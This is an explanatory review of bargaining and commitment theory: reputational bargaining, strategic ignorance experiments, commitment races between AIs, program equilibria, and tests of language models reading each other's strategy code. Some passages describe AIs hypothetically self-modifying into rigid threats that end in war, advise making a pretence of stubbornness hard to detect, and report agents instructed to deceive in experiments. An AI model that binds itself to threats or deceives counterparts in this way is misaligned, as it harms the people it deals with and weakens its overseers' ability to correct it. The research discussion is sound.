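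Suppose either player might be a stubborn type who insists on one of many possible demands. If the probability of being stubborn shrinks towards zero at the same rate for both players, their shares depend only on their patience. Two equally patient players each get half, even if one is three times as likely to be stubborn. Tatur's model gives the player more likely to be stubborn three quarters, because players in it cannot build a reputation by waiting. Theorists disagree about whether small differences in commitment matter, and the answer depends on whether bargaining takes time.

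Simulation would change the counterpart's initial belief about Alice. The counterpart would give way at once if it found that she was truly stubborn, but her insistence would no longer sway it if it found that she was only pretending. According to Wolitzky, when offers are frequent, a player known not to be stubborn can get hardly any more from an opponent that may be stubborn than by accepting the opponent's demand immediately. An agent that relies on pretending to be stubborn should therefore make the pretence as hard to detect as it can.

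Slightly better evidence does little for a stubborn Alice, however. The time she needs to convince the counterpart depends on the logarithm of her starting reputation, so raising that reputation from 1 to 2 percent shortens the time by only about 15 percent. To win immediately, she needs a simulation that leaves the counterpart almost no doubt that she is stubborn.

Real negotiations don't fit the model very closely. Wolitzky notes that unions and employers compromise more often than such models predict, and that one side rarely gives in completely. In data from eBay, buyers and sellers also offer to split the difference, which Abreu and Gul's players never do.

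### What Alice can guarantee herself

These predictions assume that each player correctly anticipates how the other will behave. Wolitzky (2012), in *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, drops that assumption. Alice announces how her demand will change over time and becomes committed to it with probability ε. She knows only that the counterpart is rational and thinks there is at least that chance that she is committed. The largest share she can guarantee herself is

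1 / (1 − ln ε),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This comes to about 30 percent of the surplus if her chance of becoming committed is 1 in 10, 13 percent if it is 1 in 1,000, and 7 percent if it is 1 in a million.

The worst case for Alice is a counterpart that expects her to give up the whole surplus soon unless she is committed. It holds out for as long as this expectation makes waiting worthwhile. The longer she doesn't give way, the more confident it becomes that she is committed, and its confidence grows faster when her demand is smaller.

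To get the full guarantee, Alice has to ask for compensation for any delay. She starts by demanding the guaranteed share, then raises her demand at the rate at which delay reduces the value of the surplus, until she is demanding all of it. The counterpart has to become certain that she is committed before she demands the whole surplus. Once it is certain, it will accept, because the terms can only get worse. If she demands the whole surplus before then, the counterpart has nothing left to gain by accepting.

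Suppose Alice starts by demanding a share *u*. In the worst case, the counterpart becomes certain when delay has reduced the surplus to 1 + *u* ln ε of its original value. Her demand reaches the whole surplus when delay has reduced the surplus to *u* of its original value. The counterpart becomes certain first if 1 + *u* ln ε is greater than *u*, or equivalently if *u* is below 1/(1 − ln ε). If ε is 1 in 10, a starting demand of 30 percent just passes this test, because 31 percent is greater than 30 percent, while a starting demand of 35 percent fails, because 19 percent is less than 35 percent.

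A bargainer who never changes her demand is guaranteed much less. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that she is committed to it, Wolitzky's formula for constant demands gives her a minimum share of only about 12 percent. She may get any larger share if her counterpart's beliefs are more favourable.

If Alice is committed, becoming easier to simulate would raise ε, the probability her counterpart assigns to her being committed. Raising ε from 0.1 to 10 percent adds 17 percentage points to her guaranteed share, while raising it from 50 to 90 percent adds 31 points, taking the share from 59 to 90 percent.

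An agent that might become committed is better off if its counterparts can't tell whether it has. If Alice has a 1 in 10 chance of being committed and her counterparts can't tell, she can guarantee herself 30 percent of the surplus. If they could all tell, she could secure the whole surplus one time in ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 10 percent. The difference almost disappears when she is very likely to be committed. At a 90 percent chance, she can guarantee herself about 90.5 percent if her counterparts can't tell, compared with about 90 percent if they can.

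### When the demand itself is hard to see

*Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) studies something closer to the reading rate. One player, the claimant, chooses how much of a surplus to take, and the other, the responder, gets an imperfect signal of that amount. The responder can accept the claim or fight it, and a fight leaves both with nothing. For example, a regulator may have only a rough idea of how much a factory pollutes when it decides whether to shut the factory down.

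In Wolitzky's model, the claimant can take more than the whole surplus, which would leave the responder worse off than if it had fought. The claimant would do this if the responder always accepted, so the responder has to fight some of the time. In every equilibrium in which the responder ever accepts, the claimant claims exactly the whole surplus, which leaves the responder indifferent between accepting and fighting. In the best of these for the claimant, the responder accepts if the signal suggests a small enough claim.

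The claimant and the responder avoid a fight more often when the signal is clearer. Suppose the surplus is 1 and the error in the signal follows a bell curve. They agree 38 percent of the time if the variance of the error is 1, and 70 percent of the time if it is 0.5. The claimant gets everything when they agree and nothing when they fight, so her average share rises by 32 percentage points. The responder gets nothing on average in either case.

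She can't achieve the same thing by describing her claim, because the responder has no reason to believe her. If she could include enough cash in her offer to make up for the biggest claim she could hide, they would never need to fight, because the responder could count the cash.

Bagwell's argument that noise destroys commitment doesn't rule out this result, because the argument applies only when the follower has a single best response to each move. Wolitzky's responder has two best responses to a claim on the whole surplus, so it can choose between them based on the signal, even though it already knows what the claimant will do. In other equilibria, the claimant claims too much and the responder always fights.

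Wolitzky finds that when players take turns making claims, each does better if the other sees its claims more clearly. This holds for the best and worst of the equilibria in which each player always makes the same claim and uses the same cutoff. This model comes closest, of the bargaining models here, to supporting the conjecture that an agent gains by being easier to read.

But the signal costs the responder nothing. Wolitzky points out that if the responder had to pay for any information at all, and the available signals satisfied his model's other assumptions, the responder would reject every claim in every equilibrium. Tommaso Denti and colleagues avoid this result by using a different kind of signal. In their equilibrium, the claimant varies her claims and the responder gets a positive share of the surplus, which gives it a reason to pay for the signal.

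## Can the counterpart refuse to look, or commit first?

A normal counterpart swerves if it learns that Alice is firm, so it might do better not to find out. It may therefore refuse to simulate her even if the simulation would be accurate and use no resources.

### When ignorance pays

Suppose the counterpart destroys its only copy of Alice's code in front of her, before she has chosen a policy. Her choice can no longer affect what the counterpart does, so she has no reason to choose the firm policy. The counterpart can work this out, so it dares, she swerves, and it gets 0. If it had kept the code, she would have chosen the firm policy and it would have got −1.

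Destroying the code works only if Alice knows about it. If the counterpart destroys the code in secret, she still expects it to read her policy, so she chooses to be firm. The counterpart then dares and they crash. They also crash if she bound herself to being firm before she saw it destroy the code. Schelling made the general point in 1960 that ignorance can help a player if the opponent recognises it and takes it into account.

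Let *b* be the probability that Alice is firm despite the refusal, because she was already bound or never heard about it. The counterpart gets −10*b* on average if it refuses to look and then dares. It gets −1 if it looks, since Alice will be firm if she expects to be read. Refusing is therefore better only if *b* is below one in ten.

A promise not to look at Alice's policy isn't enough. Once she has chosen it, the counterpart would gain by breaking the promise, because looking could save it from a crash. Alice would expect this and choose a firm policy. A refusal to look works only if it is a commitment as visible and permanent as hers.

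### Learning not to look

People can learn to refuse to look, though it takes them a while. In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) had 254 participants at the University of Copenhagen play versions of the Nash demand game over 100 points. The first player made a demand, then the second did. In three of the versions, the second player could choose, at no charge, whether to see the first player's demand. Participants kept the same role for fifteen rounds and were randomly paired with a partner each round.

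A purely selfish first player whose demand will be seen can ask for 99 points and leave the second player one. If the second player won't see the demand, the two are effectively choosing at the same time, and an equal split is the obvious outcome. The second player should therefore refuse to look if the first player will know about the refusal, and look otherwise.

| When the second player decided whether to look | Refused | Points after refusing | Points after looking |
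|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demand, and the first player was told | 70.7% | 46.3 | 31.2 |
| Before the demand, but the first player wasn't told | 18.2% | 21.4 | 33.7 |
| After the demand | 11.2% | 25.9 | 34.6 |

When first players knew about the decision, the share of second players who refused to look rose from under 40 percent at the start to over 85 percent by the end. In the other two versions, most second players looked from the beginning. *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007), an earlier write-up of the experiment, suggests that participants arrived with a habit of treating information as good and had to unlearn it.

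First players earned about 46 points on average whether the second player looked or refused to. They demanded 63 points on average when they knew the other player would look, but some second players responded by demanding too much, which left both with nothing. Pairs reached agreement 76 percent of the time after the second player looked and 93 percent of the time after a visible refusal.

These comparisons are between people who chose to look and people who chose not to, so part of the difference may reflect differences between the people themselves. The game also favored refusal more than Chicken would. Refusing led to an equal split, and the first player responded by demanding more than half in only 5 of 382 cases. Chicken has no equal split to fall back on. A counterpart that refuses to look is trying to make Alice lose, so she may be less willing to give way.

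### Refusing to learn a threshold

A closer match to Alice's position is an ultimatum game in which the responder fixes the smallest offer they will accept and the proposer can find out what it is. *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game* (Poulsen and Tan, 2006) studied a version in which the information was free and the proposer decided whether to get it while the responder was choosing the threshold. A selfish proposer should look and then offer exactly the threshold, so a responder who expects this should demand nearly everything.

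More proposers looked at the responder's threshold as the experiment went on, but most of those who looked refused to offer more than half, whatever the threshold was. Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011) report in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* that about a third of proposers stayed uninformed and offered half. Responders raised their thresholds when proposers could look, but Poulsen reports that the increase was much smaller than predicted. Overall, access to free information made proposers only slightly worse off.

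The proposers couldn't have influenced the responders by staying uninformed, because the responders set their thresholds without knowing whether the proposer would look. Their unwillingness to give in protected the proposers instead. A proposer who will offer half and no more is no worse off after reading a demand for 80, because the deal would have failed anyway.

Proposers that adopt whichever strategy has the highest payoff would have less protection. In *Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game*, Poulsen (2007) analyses an evolutionary model in which responders have thresholds and proposers have rules for using any information about those thresholds. Responders get a larger share when proposers are more likely to receive correct information and when that information is cheaper. This supports the conjecture that an agent gains by being easier to read, and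 proposers therefore have a motive to make themselves hard to inform.

Refusing to look might also provoke the other side. Conrads and Irlenbusch ran a related experiment with 592 participants in Cologne, though it concerned ignorance of the responder's payoffs rather than of a commitment. Proposers could make an offer that gave them €6 and, depending on a random draw, might leave the responder with only €1. Fifteen of 16 responders were willing to accept the €1 when the rules kept proposers ignorant of the draw, compared with 11 of 16 when proposers knew the result.

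The researchers expected responders to be less forgiving of proposers who had chosen to stay ignorant. But 7 of 12 responders accepted €1 from a proposer who had chosen not to know, compared with 14 of 35 when the proposer had chosen to find out. When responders couldn't tell whether the ignorance was deliberate, 21 of 31 accepted. The samples are small, and the difference between deliberately ignorant and informed proposers wasn't statistically significant, but there is no sign here that people punish deliberate ignorance more harshly than knowing selfishness.

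### Racing to commit

If Alice can bind herself before reading the counterpart's policy, the counterpart can also bind itself before reading hers. If both bind themselves to dare without looking, they crash and each gets −10. Policies that respond to each other's programs might prevent the crash, but neither agent has such a policy here.

Each may still have had good reason to commit. Suppose an agent that waits will give way if the other has committed, and that if neither commits, each is equally likely to give way. Let *x* be the probability Alice assigns to her counterpart having already committed. Her average payoff is −10*x* if she commits and −0.5 − 0.5*x* if she waits, so she should commit if *x* is below 1/19, or about 5 percent. If both agents put the probability at 2 percent, both commit and they crash, even though each thought a crash was very unlikely.

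The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes the general problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considers agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions, regardless of how their options came about. Such agents will threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to credible threats, so whichever commits first can largely control the other. The order depends on what each agent has learned about the other by the time it chooses, not on clock time.

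The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more about the world and each other before committing, but each gains individually by committing sooner, when it knows less. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they go to war.

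The two standards can easily conflict. Suppose Alice and her counterpart are dividing 100 units, but the counterpart has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could get, which is 100 for Alice and 50 for the counterpart, so Alice gets about 67 and the counterpart 33. If Alice has bound herself to the second standard and the counterpart to the first, their demands add up to 117, and each considers its own demand fair and the other side a bully.

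One objection is that capable agents would see this coming and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they will weigh the benefits of further thought, but the pressure to commit will make them stop thinking sooner than they otherwise should. Another objection is that costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that people can't bind themselves at will, whereas an AI might only need to alter its code. A friend of his used to threaten, as a toddler, to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he couldn't commit to anything. He isn't certain that the problem is big, and describes his claims as weakly held.

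### Crude commitments are easy to read

If the conjecture of Macé and colleagues is right, the race could get worse. An agent that commits before thinking much will probably choose a crude rule, such as "dare whatever happens". A carefully considered rule would have exceptions, and a counterpart would have to work harder to find out when they apply. If crude rules are easier to read, an agent has another reason to commit early.

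For example, if 5 percent of counterparts are crazy and 99 percent of normal ones can read Alice, a crude firm rule gives her the same average of −0.595 as before. With more thought, she could find a rule that recognises half of the crazy counterparts and swerves for them. This would raise her average to −0.37 if 99 percent of normal counterparts could still read her. But if only 90 percent of them can read the more complicated rule, she averages −1.225, which is worse than with the crude rule.

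On the other hand, commitments that are quick to read can prevent collisions. Suppose two agents each pick a random moment in the same day to commit, and each goes ahead unless it has learned by then that the other has committed. If reading a commitment takes six hours, about 44 percent of pairs will commit in ignorance of each other. If it takes one hour, only about 8 percent will. This improvement assumes that the agents don't change their timing, but faster reading increases the reward for committing first. If both rush to commit within the first hour, a one-hour reading time is too long for either to learn of the other's commitment before making its own.

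### Can better reasoning end the race?

An updateless counterpart doesn't have to avoid information. It can read that Alice is firm and dare anyway, if it judged that policy best at the outset. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this kind of objection in reply to Martín Soto's essay on updatelessness. He rejects the description of updatelessness as a fear of information, and argues that a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant unless another agent specifically punishes it for learning. An agent that stayed ignorant without facing such punishment would lose some of its own value.

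Soto's trade-off concerns how far an agent's actions should depend on what it learns, not whether it should learn. A counterpart that swerves whenever it reads a firm policy gives agents like Alice a reason to be firm, but one that dares regardless crashes into every Alice who is firm anyway. Daring regardless is better only if fewer than one in ten such agents would be firm anyway, and the counterpart has to estimate that fraction from its prior.

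Two updateless agents can therefore crash without either making a reasoning mistake. Suppose Alice thinks only 5 percent of counterparts would dare regardless of her policy, so she is firm. The counterpart thinks only 5 percent of agents like Alice would be firm against a counterpart that ignores their policies, so it dares. Each has chosen the best policy given its own prior. Soto likens this to agents with different notions of fairness, and says he has seen no convincing argument that most superintelligences would converge on compatible beliefs. Anthony DiGiovanni also argues that sound decision theory does not remove bargaining failure.

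Soto attributes to Yudkowsky the view that superintelligent agents would surely be clever enough to avoid such waste. Soto answers that some tasks get harder as the agent gets smarter. A more intelligent player finds it easier to beat a human at Go, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Smarter bargainers will find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to take a bit more than their share. Soto allows that coordination might improve faster, but regards this as a further assumption that needs support.

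Another participant in that discussion proposed a compromise: an agent that updates on the results of its own calculations but not on what it observes. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, so it needn't rush to commit. But simulating Alice is a calculation, so a counterpart of this kind would find out that she is firm, update, and swerve. The participant was willing to lose some value this way. Soto doubts that all other agents would refrain from exploiting such an agent.

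### Commit before you look

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) disputes the time pressure. It considers AIs so far apart that they can influence each other only through simulation. Such an AI can think for as long as it likes, provided that it commits before it simulates the other and before it has used so much computing power on its decision that nobody else can simulate it.

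Each side then commits without seeing the other's commitment, which could still lead to a crash. The post's remedy is to make the penalties gradual. Suppose two agents share a pie, and each commits to taking 51 percent. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, then a further half a percentage point for every point its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 percent. In the Nash demand game, the same small overlap would leave both with nothing.

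The further penalty deters agents from demanding too much. Without it, an agent could demand 70 percent in case the other asked for only 30, and if the other asked for more, it would still keep everything that a modest demand could have brought it. The penalty also means that large overlaps destroy much of the pie. Two agents that each demanded 60 percent would keep 20 percent each, and two that each demanded two thirds would keep nothing. The post relies on superintelligent agents guessing each other's demands well enough to avoid this.

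The post also considers agents so simple that they resemble a rock with an ultimatum written on it. Nobody can negotiate with a rock, so giving in seems to be the best response. The post argues that a more intelligent agent would have to have created any powerful agent of this kind, and that others should respond to the creator. A commenter adds that rejecting a rock's unfair offer punishes the earlier decision to make the rock, and that if unfair bargainers often hide behind rocks, others will learn to suspect every rock. If Alice has made herself closed-minded so that others can read her easily, she is much like such a rock. A counterpart that reasons this way may refuse her demand because it can so easily see why she adopted it.

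The post's author became less confident the day after publication, and added a note on 13 April 2025 conceding that an agent might accidentally imagine the other accurately enough to be influenced before it has committed. The author still gave the solution a 75 percent chance of working.

Three days later the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any rock that became one without foreseeing the exception. This would spare the agent some crashes without encouraging anyone to become a rock, because the exception excludes those who did so to exploit it. But if agents generally adopt the exception, becoming a rock without thinking about the exception is advantageous after all, and the race may return. The author continued to defend only the more modest claim that gradual penalties stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

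The worry about accidental imagining matters for the conjecture because a very simple policy may be hard to ignore as well as easy to read. A counterpart can avoid learning what a long, complicated policy would do by declining to run it, but it can hardly avoid understanding "dare whatever happens", which it can work out without running anything. The counterpart can still avoid learning whether Alice follows that policy, as long as nothing else it knows about her reveals this.

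## Can two agents that read each other's programs do better?

In the encounters so far, one agent has bound itself and the other has had to respond. If both agents are programs, each could make its action depend on the other's code. In what game theorists call a program game, each player submits a program that takes the other's code as input and then chooses that player's action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player would gain by changing only their own. Since the players commit to rules instead of actions, they might avoid the crashes that commitment races can cause.

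### Cooperating with a copy

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by one unit and raises the other player's by three. The table uses the payoffs from *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) and lists Alice's first.

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
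|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Alice defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Alice gets one unit more by defecting, whatever the counterpart does. The same is true for the counterpart, so they both defect and each get 1, although each could have had 3 by cooperating.

Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each found a program that solves this problem, and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea into a general theory in 2004. The program cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the program defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither player can gain by switching to another program.

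For this to work, the two programs have to match exactly. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an interview by Daniel Filan, Oesterheld points out that an extra space would break the agreement, as would writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", which means the same thing. Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that a copy-checker written in C++ and another written in Python would defect against each other. Players who write their programs independently therefore need a test based on what the other program does rather than how it is written.

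### Stopping an endless simulation

Alice could submit a program that runs her counterpart's program and copies its action. But if her counterpart submits the same program, the two programs run each other forever and neither outputs an action.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a small change in which the program cooperates with some small probability ε without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move.

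Suppose both players submit this program with ε set to 0.1. Alice's program has a one in ten chance of cooperating immediately. If it doesn't, it runs the counterpart's program, which has the same chance of stopping there, and so on. The chain averages 1/ε, or ten, runs, and fewer than one chain in a hundred goes beyond 44. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the result of the one it ran, back up to Alice's. Both players therefore always cooperate, though the time it takes is random.

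To see whether defecting pays, let *p* be the probability that the counterpart's program cooperates with Alice's. Hers then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*. The counterpart gets 1 if both defect, loses one unit when it cooperates and gains three when she does, so on average it gets

1 − *p* + 3(ε + (1 − ε)*p*) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*p*.

The counterpart's expected payoff rises with *p* as long as ε is below 2/3, so it does best to cooperate every time. With ε at 0.1, always defecting would earn it 1.3 instead of 3. Above 2/3, Alice cooperates so often regardless of what the counterpart does that defecting earns more. A smaller ε lowers a defector's payoff but lengthens the chain of simulations. At 0.01, a defector gets only 1.03, but the chain averages a hundred runs.

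Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The program instead copies the opponent's move in a simulated run.

With three players, each program has two others to simulate, so each run starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. If ε is 0.1, each run starts an average of 1.8 new ones, so the number of simulations tends to grow exponentially.

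### Proving instead of simulating

A program can also look for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperate if it finds one and defect if it doesn't. The idea comes from unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev, and *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) developed it.

Two of these programs cooperate when they meet, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. They can both find the proof they need because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem.

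Let P be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy. If there is a proof of P, the program will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can establish this from the code. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

An unlimited search for proofs might never end, so nobody could run this version of the program. Critch showed that the argument still works if the program considers only proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough. Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell developed the approach further in 2022, and Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since used a computer to check proofs of this kind (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026). As long as the proof system never proves anything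 false, nobody can trick such a program into cooperating with a defector.

The basic version also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn it 4 instead of 3. A stricter version, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects.

Oesterheld (2022) shows that his simulating program and three types of proof-searching program all cooperate with one another, as long as ε is no more than 2/3 and PrudentBot tolerates programs that occasionally cooperate with a defector. Players can therefore read each other's programs in quite different ways and still cooperate, although none of these four programs cooperates with the copy-checker.

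The methods differ in what they require of the other program. Cooper and colleagues point out that proving anything about a large neural network's output may be difficult or impossible, whereas anyone who has the network can run it. Reading code also used to be very hard in practice. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) describes a 2013 tournament for programs with access to each other's code, in which the top three finishers ignored that code and played randomly.

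### Readable programs can still clash

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In bargaining, they also disagree about which agreement to reach, and reading each other's programs doesn't settle that.

Suppose Alice and her counterpart are dividing 100 units in the Nash demand game. Each submits a program that demands its share of a 60–40 split if the other program is the matching one, and demands everything otherwise. This is an equilibrium, because a player who submits anything else gets nothing. But the same construction works for a 70–30 split, and even for a wasteful one that gives each player 30. Tennenholtz and Ariel Rubinstein both proved general results of this kind, called folk theorems. If Alice's program is written for a 60–40 split in her favour and the counterpart's for a 60–40 split in its own, both programs demand everything and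 both players get nothing.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which the clash comes from reasonable beliefs. AI assistants for Alice and her counterpart each choose one of three slots for a meeting. The first is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to her counterpart, the second is worth 1 to Alice and 3 to her counterpart, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

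Alice might expect the counterpart's program to hold out for the second slot unless hers always picks the first, in which case it accepts the first too. That would be sensible, because it exploits soft opponents and avoids a clash with stubborn ones. Her best response to it is to submit "always the first slot". If the counterpart reasons the same way, it submits "always the second slot". Both programs then ignore what they read, even though each can read the other perfectly, and the two agents never meet.

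### A fallback that gives nothing away

DiGiovanni and colleagues try to reduce the harm from such clashes. They build on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the players' strategies that never leave either player worse off. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery for it, giving each the same chance it would have had of winning the war.

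In this version, each player's program contains a default program and a procedure for renegotiating. If the other program also has such a procedure, the first program works out what the two defaults would do together. If the result is wasteful and both programs accept the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they do what their defaults would have done.

Alice may worry that this will weaken her position, and in Chicken it can. Suppose her default is to dare, and she adds a clause that if the counterpart's program would also dare, they toss a coin to decide who swerves. Each then averages −0.5 instead of crashing. But a normal counterpart that would have swerved for −1 now does better by binding itself to dare and relying on the coin, so Alice's average payoff against such counterparts falls from 0 to −0.5.

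She can avoid this by accepting only outcomes that leave the counterpart with −1, which is what it would get by giving way. The counterpart can add a similar clause that leaves Alice with −1. Suppose each player loses one unit if both swerve. That outcome satisfies both clauses, so two programs that would otherwise crash both swerve, and each player ends up nine units better off. A stubborn counterpart gets no more than one that gives way, so Alice's clause gives no one a reason to be stubborn.

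DiGiovanni and colleagues prove a general version of this. An outcome is efficient if neither player could do better without the other doing worse. Under the paper's assumptions, each player can add a clause to its program without lowering its expected payoff, and if both do so, each gets at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In Chicken that payoff is −1. In the meeting example it is 1, so the assistants would no longer miss each other, which would give both people 0.

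Each program can list all the outcomes it would accept instead of naming a single one, and a rule then picks an efficient outcome that appears on both lists. The lists also have to depend on the other player's program. If Alice always accepted the third slot, the rule might choose it even when the other player would have agreed to something she liked better.

The result has limits. Both players have to be certain that the other won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate. Each program must also recognise the other's procedure, which brings back some of the brittleness of checking for copies. The guarantee is only a minimum, so the players may still fail to agree on anything better. If Alice is firm and her crazy counterpart has no suitable clause, they will still crash.

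### When private information blocks a deal

Two agents may also fail to agree because one knows something that the other doesn't. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023) give the example of a country that makes a neighbour a final offer to divide a disputed territory. If the neighbour refuses, the two countries fight. The neighbour knows whether its army is strong, but the first country doesn't.

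Suppose the territory is worth 1 and a war costs each side 0.1. A strong neighbour would win 80 percent of the time, so it expects 0.7 from fighting. A weak one would win 40 percent of the time and expects 0.3. If the first country thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that the neighbour is strong, it does best to offer 0.3, which gives it 0.58 on average. Offering 0.7 would always secure peace but leave it with only 0.3. A strong neighbour therefore refuses the offer of 0.3 and they fight, although both would prefer a peaceful split that gives the neighbour 0.75.

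The neighbour could prevent the war by letting in inspectors. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences, which the first country could then attack by surprise. If such an attack would do enough damage, a strong neighbour does better to keep the inspectors out and fight.

Di Giovanni and Clifton let each side make its disclosure depend on the other's commitments. For example, the neighbour could admit the inspectors only if the first country is bound to offer a fair division and not to attack. They prove that any achievable set of average payoffs can then occur in equilibrium, provided each player gets at least what it could secure if the others punished it. This includes efficient outcomes that the players could not reach by disclosing unconditionally or not at all. The proof assumes that nobody can fake what is disclosed. They also extend Oesterheld's method of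 stopping a chain of simulations to build programs that disclose conditionally.

Alice could show her code only to programs that are bound not to misuse what they find. This partly addresses the worry that an agent has to reveal its secrets to make its commitments readable. Alice would still have to agree on a division with her counterpart, because many divisions remain equilibria.

### Responsive policies that are easy to read

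Oesterheld's simulating program is only a few lines long, yet its behavior depends on the program it plays against. Alice's firm policy with a fallback clause is also short. So an agent that wants others to read its policy doesn't have to choose an unconditional demand, even if the agent is closed-minded.

If Alice can read her counterpart's program, she can also try to tell crazy counterparts from normal ones. If 5 percent are crazy, swerving only for programs that would dare no matter what hers did raises her average from −0.5 to −0.05, as long as normal counterparts keep giving way. But once normal counterparts learn about this exception, they have a reason to submit such programs themselves. If they do, she gets −1 every time. Because others may exploit a condition they can easily read, Alice has to consider which programs it will encourage them to write.

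A fallback clause suggests that a policy can sometimes respond to ideas Alice hasn't had yet and still be readable. Her clause could accept any outcome that gives her at least −1 and the counterpart no more than −1, including arrangements that neither of them has thought of. The counterpart can check this clause without predicting what she will think of, although they have to agree on what a new arrangement is worth to each of them.

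This doesn't help with the idea that made an open-minded Alice swerve. When she thinks of crazy counterparts, she considers giving way to a dare, and giving way raises the counterpart's payoff from −1 to 0. A clause that denies the counterpart any gain rules this out. To predict whether she will give way, one still has to work out how her beliefs would change.

A simulation shows what Alice does after having the ideas that came up in that run, while a proof could in principle cover every idea she might have, by showing that she will answer a dare with a dare whatever she comes to believe. But if that is provable, no idea can change her response, so she is in effect closed-minded about dares.

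### What language models do with readable programs

Researchers have recently begun to test how well AI systems read and write such programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

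The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84 percent when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on strategies that used randomness. The best score is below the 90 percent reading rate above which firmness can benefit Alice, but "always dare" should be much easier to predict than most of these strategies. If models can read complicated code nearly as well as simple code, a simple policy gives her less of an advantage.

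In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each program could read the opponent's code while it played. After every ten-round game, the agents saw each other's programs and wrote new ones. There were ten independent runs of ten games each. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoffs, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

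Programs examined their opponent's code most in the first game and much less after that. The agents still responded to each other, but they mostly did the analysis themselves between games instead of leaving it to their programs. Another language model judged that only about 10 percent of later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous one. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the programs generally became more complicated.

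Agents instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. In a model of how a population of the three types would evolve, purely payoff-maximising agents took over in the coin game, while either the cooperative or the deceptive type could become established in the Prisoner's Dilemma. All these agents used the same underlying model, so agents built on other models might behave differently.

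Glass replaced code with strategies written in ordinary language. In each pairing, one player could split 60 units equally with the other or keep them all, and a language model read both strategies and decided which choice that player's strategy implied. Pairing nine strategies with each other and themselves, in both roles, produced 81 decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 made the decisions first, and two other models agreed with it on 79 and 78 of them.

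A strategy called Mirror, which shares only with opponents that would share with it, scored highest at 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for never sharing. For each of the two unconditional strategies, some conditional strategy did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. This result depends on the nine strategies Glass chose, and the game has no equivalent of a crash, so it doesn't test a threat like Alice's. The result does show that a policy can do well because it is both readable and conditional.

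When a recipient's strategy was misread and failed to persuade the other player to share, the recipient lost about five times as much as a player gives up by sharing. Glass's method avoided the endless regress. When Mirror meets Mirror, it is equally consistent for both to share or both to keep everything, and the language model chose sharing. Glass attributes this choice to the model, not to the strategies. A model less inclined to share might have chosen the other outcome.

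In practice, agents will often know only part of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might face. In their simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, more accurate information allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and made cooperation more likely to emerge in an evolving population.

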